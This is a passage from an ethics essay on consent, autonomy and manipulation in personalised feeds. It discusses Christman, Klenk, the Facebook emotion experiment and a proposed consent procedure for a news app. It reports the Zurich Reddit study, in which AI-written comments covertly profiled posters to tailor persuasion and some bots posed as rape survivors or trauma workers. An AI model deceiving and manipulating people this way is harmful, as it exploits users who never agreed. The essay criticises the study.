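In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) admits that a person's view of a trait can differ from her view of how she got it. Someone might love playing the piano but hate the methods of the teacher who taught her. His later version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, handles this better by asking whether the person would disown the trait itself once she knew how it had developed. His example is a devoted revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured. If she would reject her commitment on learning that this was its only source, she isn't autonomous in holding it. By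 contrast, someone can think her upbringing was too strict and still be happy with the person it made her.

The test gives a plausible answer for the woman on the train. Suppose she learns that the feed began offering restoration clips after she opened one by accident, and continued because they held her attention. If she doesn't mind and still wants to see them, the taste is hers, and so is a decision based on it. If she feels that the app gave her the taste and wants to be rid of it, her yes in April is poor evidence that she authorised anything. Christman also requires that she be able to change a trait she rejects, so a user who rejected her taste but couldn't stop watching would fail the test too.

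Christman accepts that irrelevant details of the imagined situation could change the result of a test of what someone would think. A review of his later book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two further objections. The first is that a person who has never examined her life could count as fully autonomous, provided that she wouldn't mind what she found if she did. The second is that if only her imagined reaction matters, other people can judge her autonomy on her behalf.

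The second objection is more serious for companies, because any company could claim that its users wouldn't mind. Companies should therefore have to ask their users. But Glickman and Sharot's experiments showed that people are poor judges of what has influenced them, so a user trying to work out how her taste developed needs a record of what the app showed her.

The feed may also have changed the standards by which she judges that record. Christman rules out reflection distorted by things like drugs, intimidation or a severely limited education. A month of pleasant clips is much milder than any of these, and it is hard to say at what point it would count as distortion. A company could avoid the problem by asking on the first day, before the feed has had any effect, but that is when she knows least about the feed. If it asks later, she will know more but will also have been influenced more.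 Asking at both times would at least show whether her answer has changed.

### Influence that people don't notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. They call an influence covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. They think the harm to her autonomy is more fundamental than any money she loses.

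If they are right, covert influence and consent are hard to combine, because nobody can authorise something without knowing it is happening. A person could still agree to it in general terms beforehand. People who join a drug trial agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, but they know about both possibilities and can leave.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. A guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees what is going on. Unnoticed influence isn't always manipulative either, since a patient may never notice what a nurse did during an operation. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could reply that a person who recognises a guilt trip and gives in either acted for a bad reason or was pressured so heavily that it was coercion. Klenk prefers to define manipulation as careless influence,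 which roughly means that the influencer doesn't care whether his method gives the other person good reasons.

The two definitions differ on whether a consent notice can end manipulation. If manipulation must be hidden, a company can stop manipulating people by explaining clearly what it does. On Klenk's view, a company that picks whatever holds a user's attention, with no concern for whether she has any reason to watch, is still manipulating her after the explanation. Klenk's definition seems the better guide for feeds. Defaults often still influence people who have read about them, so a company shouldn't be able to make an influence acceptable just by describing it.

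### The case for inferring without asking

These requirements may seem excessive, because people infer each other's values every day without asking. A bookseller who notices that a customer buys books about shipbuilding puts a new one aside for her. Someone works out from a colleague's lunches that he cares about animals, and chooses a restaurant that suits him. If they had to get consent first, everyday life would be much harder, and people would lose much of what they like about being known. It isn't obvious why software should need permission for something that is considerate when a person does it.

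A bookseller who learns a customer's preferences differs from a hidden AI partly because she can see him. She knows roughly what he can learn from her purchases, and she can correct his mistakes. He can't compare her with a million other customers or rearrange the shop each night to keep her there longer. Most of these differences concern what happens after the inference, so they are better reasons to ask her consent for use and influence than for the inference itself.

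People object to some inferences even when a person makes them rather than an AI. Few would defend an employer who studied an applicant's shopping to guess whether she was pregnant, even if he did it without software. So the fact that people routinely make inferences about each other doesn't show that all inference is acceptable, but it does show that a company needn't ask separately about every minor inference that its users expect and can easily correct.

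This is close to Solove's rule about reasonable expectations, and it seems a sensible limit on when consent is necessary. But it helps only with users who know that the app draws conclusions about them. The bookseller's customer expects him to remember her, but a person who thinks everyone sees the same clips doesn't expect the app to infer anything about her. A company therefore can't defend its inferences by comparing itself to the bookseller until it has told her that it makes them.

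### Research without consent

Researchers have more experience than companies with deciding when they may study people who haven't agreed. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls voluntary consent "absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts. Later rules are less absolute. Under the US regulations known as the Common Rule, an ethics board can waive consent if:

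- the study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life;
- the researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver;
- they couldn't practicably do it without identifiable data, if they use any;
- the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare; and
- they inform participants afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Facebook's emotion experiment is the best-known test of these ideas online. For a week in January 2012, the company altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people, leaving out some of their friends' positive posts or some of the negative ones. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The paper said users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy. Cornell University, where two of the researchers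 had worked on the study, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

The policy couldn't have provided consent in Faden and Beauchamp's first sense. Many of the users Eslami and colleagues later interviewed didn't know the feed was filtered, and people who don't know about a filter can't authorise a company to adjust it.

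A waiver of consent would have been easier to defend. The average effect was tiny, and telling people in advance that Facebook was hiding cheerful posts would have spoiled the experiment. Facebook also changed its feed regularly without studying how people felt, and those changes could do more harm than a careful test. But the effect could have been larger than average on someone who was already depressed. The company could have asked for volunteers for unspecified experiments and could easily have told participants afterwards. The experiment probably met the condition about risk for most people, but not the one about informing them.

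In the 2025 case, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers inferred personal traits and used them to persuade people. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments over about four months. The comments received 137 "deltas", the mark users give to comments that changed their view, or about one for every 13 comments.

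The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of reply. For one kind, a language model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their past posts, and a second model used the guesses to tailor its argument. These replies were the most persuasive. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, some bots claimed to be rape survivors or to work with trauma patients. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it appeared, but readers didn't know an AI had written it.

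Separating the four permissions helps show that the users had not agreed to let a program compile a profile from years of their posts and use it on them under a false identity. They had chosen to post in public, where they could hardly object to being read and where other members might well guess their age or politics. They had also invited people to change their minds. ZME Science's *University of Zurich researchers secretly deployed AI bots on Reddit* reports that the forum's moderators complained that the AI had targeted people in ways "they did not sign up for".

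American rules didn't bind a Swiss university, but the experiment would have been hard to justify under them. False stories about rape and trauma are hard to call minimal risk when real survivors may have been reading the forum. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, so it could be studied without experimenting on unsuspecting members.

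Unlike Facebook's experiment, this one went before an ethics committee. Ho (2025) reports in the *Washington Post* that the committee reviewed it as part of a project of four studies. The university said the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. After the protests, the researchers dropped their plans to publish.

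Barocas and Nissenbaum point to medicine, where experts must agree that a treatment or study is worth its risks before a patient sees a consent form, so her signature isn't her only protection. Online, companies often treat consent as permission for almost anything. The Reddit case suggests that the experts also need the power to refuse approval.

### Rights over what a company infers

People could also have rights over inferences they never agreed to. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that data protection law currently fails to protect people from the risks of inferences drawn by AI and large-scale data analysis. They propose that before drawing a high-risk inference, a company should have to justify it by explaining why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. The person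 could then challenge an inference she considered unreasonable.

In a text on the proposal, the Oxford Internet Institute calls for standards for when it is acceptable to infer someone's politics, sexual orientation or mental health from data such as their clicks. It also calls for minimum requirements for testing such methods before and after companies start using them.

Mühlhoff thinks this right is too weak, because an accurate prediction can harm someone as much as a mistaken one. If an insurer correctly infers that a customer is depressed and raises her premium, a more accurate prediction won't help her. That is a good reason not to let accuracy justify every use of a prediction. Requiring accuracy would still prevent some harm, and a company that had to prove its method reliable might be unable to do so.

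Inferences about values would be especially hard to prove. A lender can check a prediction about repayment by waiting to see who repays. To check whether the woman cares about craftsmanship, the company has little to go on except what she says and more of her behaviour, which has the same problems as before. Her own account may be flattering or mistaken, but if the estimate is used only to choose clips for her, nobody has a better claim than she does to decide what it should be.

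### A consent procedure for a news app

A news app that wanted real consent could start everyone on a front page arranged by its editors. After a week, when readers know what that page is like, it could show them this:

> We would like to record which articles you open and how long you read them. From this we would guess which of 12 topics you like to read about and which of five concerns, such as your local area, matter to you. We would use these guesses only to arrange your front page. The guesses may be wrong, and a page arranged this way may change what interests you. If you say no, you will keep the editors' page at the same price.

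The message covers recording, inference, use and influence in about 90 words. It can be this short without misleading the reader because the company has limited what it will infer, which avoids the transparency paradox. The company makes a single request because a reader can't have a personalised page without recording and inference. The permissions are separate in principle, but asking about each would add to her fatigue without giving her a useful choice.

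People can agree to things they haven't read, so the app would check a reader's understanding with three questions, each with four possible answers. The questions might cover what the app could conclude if she opened five crime stories because they were at the top of the page, whether advertisers get the app's guesses, and what happens if she refuses. Someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in 64. A reader who failed could see an explanation and try once more with new questions. If she failed again, she would keep the editors' page. Readers who said they were under 16 would also keep it. Some of them would be competent to decide, but they would lose little by waiting.

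Valid consent would require that refusing not put the reader at a disadvantage. A reader who refused would get the editors' page, with the same articles, the same price and no extra advertising. The buttons for accepting and refusing would be the same size, with neither selected in advance, because defaults can greatly change how many people give permission. The app wouldn't ask her again for a year or treat her refusal as a clue about her. It also wouldn't do what Target did to its customers and apply models built from other people's data to her.

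A panel independent of the company would have to approve the list of inferences and the company's plans for using them before the app showed the message to anyone. The panel could reject an inference even if readers were willing to accept it. The company would also have to show the panel how often readers agreed with its inferences. This follows the practice in medicine and would give the panel the binding power that the Zurich committee lacked.

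Each reader would have a page where she could see, correct and delete the app's guesses about what she cares about, with the evidence for each one. It might say that the app thinks her local area matters to her because she finished nine articles about it, eight of which had been at the top of her feed. If she had read them only because they were at the top, she could spot the mistake. She could change the guess or mark the articles as reading for work, and the app would have to accept her correction, since she is the best available authority on what she cares about. If she deleted a guess, the app would also stop using the records behind it so that it couldn't make the same guess from them again.

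**Renewing consent.** Three months later, the app would return her to the editors' page for a week and then show her how her front page and her reading had changed. Crime might have gone from 10% of the articles at the top of her page to 35%, and from 12% of her reading to 30%. The app would then ask whether she wanted to keep the personalised page, start again with no guesses or stop. She would be applying Christman's test herself, with a record of what had happened. If she didn't reply, personalisation would end.

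After that, the app would ask for consent once a year, and also before inferring something new or using its guesses in a new way. Solove describes how American law once required companies to get a customer's consent each time they disclosed which video she had watched. After lobbying by Netflix, Congress let a single consent cover everything she watched for two years, which might include videos she would rather have kept to herself. Longer intervals make such surprises more likely, but asking about every article would exhaust people, so a year is a compromise.

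A reader might consent in the first week and refuse after three months, or the reverse. She gave the first answer before the personalised page could influence her and the second after she had tried it, so neither is clearly more authoritative. The app would follow the refusal. If that were a mistake, she would have spent some time with a page arranged by editors, and she could change her mind at any time.
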